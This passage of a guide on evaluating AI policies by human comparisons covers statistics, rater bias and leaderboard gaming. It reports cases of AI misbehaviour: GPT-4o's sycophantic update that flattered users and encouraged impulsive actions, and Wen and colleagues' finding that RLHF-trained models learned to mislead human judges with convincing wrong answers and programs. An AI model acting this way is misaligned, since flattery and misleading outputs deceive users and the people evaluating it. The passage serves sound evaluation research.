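Both policies should answer the same prompts, or start from the same states if they control a robot. The developer should draw these prompts from the expected use of the policy and leave out any she used in training or selection. Raters should not know which policy produced which answer, and each policy should appear first half the time. If raters pick the first answer 60% of the time when they can't tell the difference, a new policy that always appears first would win 60% of comparisons without being any better.

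A new prompt usually adds more information than another comparison on an old one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. In his example with evenly spread difficulty, 400 questions answered four times each give only as much precision as 800 questions answered once. For testing a utility model, however, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that comparing more responses per prompt helped predict the results of best-of-n sampling, although the benefit quickly shrank when annotation was limited.

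The finalists should share prompts with each other as well. Some prompts are easier for all of them, and taking the difference prompt by prompt removes that variation. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half, which is worth as much as doubling the number of comparisons. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

Judgements from the same person are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will repeatedly favour the wordier policy. If each rater makes m judgements, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of comparisons is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.05, 1,600 comparisons from 200 raters are equivalent to about 1,190 independent ones. The same number from 40 raters is equivalent to only about 540, which is too few to detect a win rate of 55% reliably.

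Ignoring groups of related items is a common mistake when calculating standard errors. Miller found that standard errors for one reading test were three times as large once he accounted for questions sharing a passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

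Raters should be able to call a tie, and the developer should decide beforehand to count it as half a win. If a third of pairs are ties and the new policy wins 55% of the rest, its win rate is 53.3%. She needs about 1,170 comparisons to get roughly 780 decided ones. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, also lets people vote "both bad". The developer should count these votes separately, because two unacceptable answers can tie.

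A short null test can show whether the procedure is biased. The developer adds pairs whose answers both come from the current policy, randomly labels one answer in each pair "new", and checks that the "new" answers win about half the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such a test, along with cases where there is a known difference.

A fitted utility can also reduce the number of comparisons the test needs, if it only helps choose which answers people judge. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) tried this on votes from Chatbot Arena, using reward models to help predict people's votes. When the budget covered 30–50% of the records, adaptive selection needed 37–48% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same precision. The study estimated how votes would change if the site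 showed different kinds of model pair equally often, so the saving may differ in a test of one policy.

### Failures that a win rate hides

A severe failure in 1% of answers lowers the win rate by at most one point. If the new policy wins 56% of its other comparisons, it still wins 55.4% overall and will probably pass. Random testing is also a slow way to find rare failures. After 1,600 answers with no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 530, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers with no severe failures, three times the whole budget.

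The developer should therefore look for failures where she expects them. Suppose a policy fails badly on 10% of prompts about drug doses but on only 0.2% of all prompts. A random sample of 1,600 prompts would produce about three failures, while 600 prompts about drug doses would produce about 60. These 600 come from the 1,000 comparisons she set aside at the start. People check each answer against a written definition of a severe failure, so two bad answers count as two failures, not as a tie. An AI judge can search a larger sample for suspicious answers, but people need to check how many failures it misses.

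### When people prefer the wrong policy

The plan so far assumes that people prefer the better policy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, supporting their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's user tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

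Testing the update on more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore raise both the training reward and the test result. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A person comparing two answers can't see what weeks of constant agreement might do. OpenAI gives no figures for its user tests, so the case doesn't show how strongly people preferred the update. It has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

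In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

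| Task and training reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The judges rated outputs one at a time, but if people prefer an output they approve of to one they don't, and otherwise call a tie, the increases in approval correspond to win rates of 53% to 57%. At those win rates, a final test with 1,600 comparisons would usually pass policies that are hardly better at the task.

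The judges made more mistakes on programs after the models were trained, even though they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests of their own. The trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a judge wrote. The training reward had a similar weakness because it checked only the two simplest tests. People's ratings correlated at 0.59 with this reward but only 0.49 with true correctness. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

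### Submitting many models and publishing one

Public leaderboards add another way to game comparisons. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes and ranks language models by the resulting score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that some companies tested many private versions on the site before publishing a score for one. The team counted 27 private versions from Meta before the company released Llama 4. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

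Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to show how much luck affects scores. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one passage that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing twenty raises it by 50. They can't both be right, because more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate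 of 51.6%. A rough calculation for 50 identical models gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible.

The technical note behind the reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. A good test should pick the better version if there is one. Luck matters mainly while there are few votes. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) supports this with a proof that selection bias builds up while candidates are close and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

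Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions of a model, but the score of any version they release stays preliminary until it has received enough fresh votes. This second sample removes the luck from the published score, but it doesn't help if a company has tailored the model to voters' tastes. The site's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). More votes would only have confirmed that voters liked it. Willison objected that hiding the scores of discarded versions encourages companies to game the site and makes it harder to see how good their models usually are.

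### Telling the two kinds of error apart

Fresh human comparisons expose errors in what a fitted utility predicts people will prefer. They don't expose cases where people prefer the wrong thing, because the new raters make the same mistake. To find those cases, the developer needs a check that uses better information than ordinary raters have, such as a reference answer, a full set of tests or an expert without a time limit.

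| Fitted score | Fresh comparisons | Better-informed check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | no gain | no gain | the utility is wrong about people's preferences |
| rises | gain | no gain | the raters share the error |
| rises | gain | gain | the policy has improved |
| rises | no gain | gain | the raters miss a real improvement |

If the utility is wrong, the developer can refit it to the fresh comparisons. Refitting won't help if the raters are wrong, so she has to give them more time or better information, or replace them.

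If a slow check takes ten times as long as an ordinary comparison, the developer can do 40 slow checks in the time set aside for the 400 comparisons left in the reserve. That is too few to rank two similar policies, but enough to show whether the new policy is winning with answers that are convincing but wrong. The developer can pick 40 of the new policy's wins at random and ask an expert to check the winning answers. If a quarter of those answers are wrong, the expert should find about ten.
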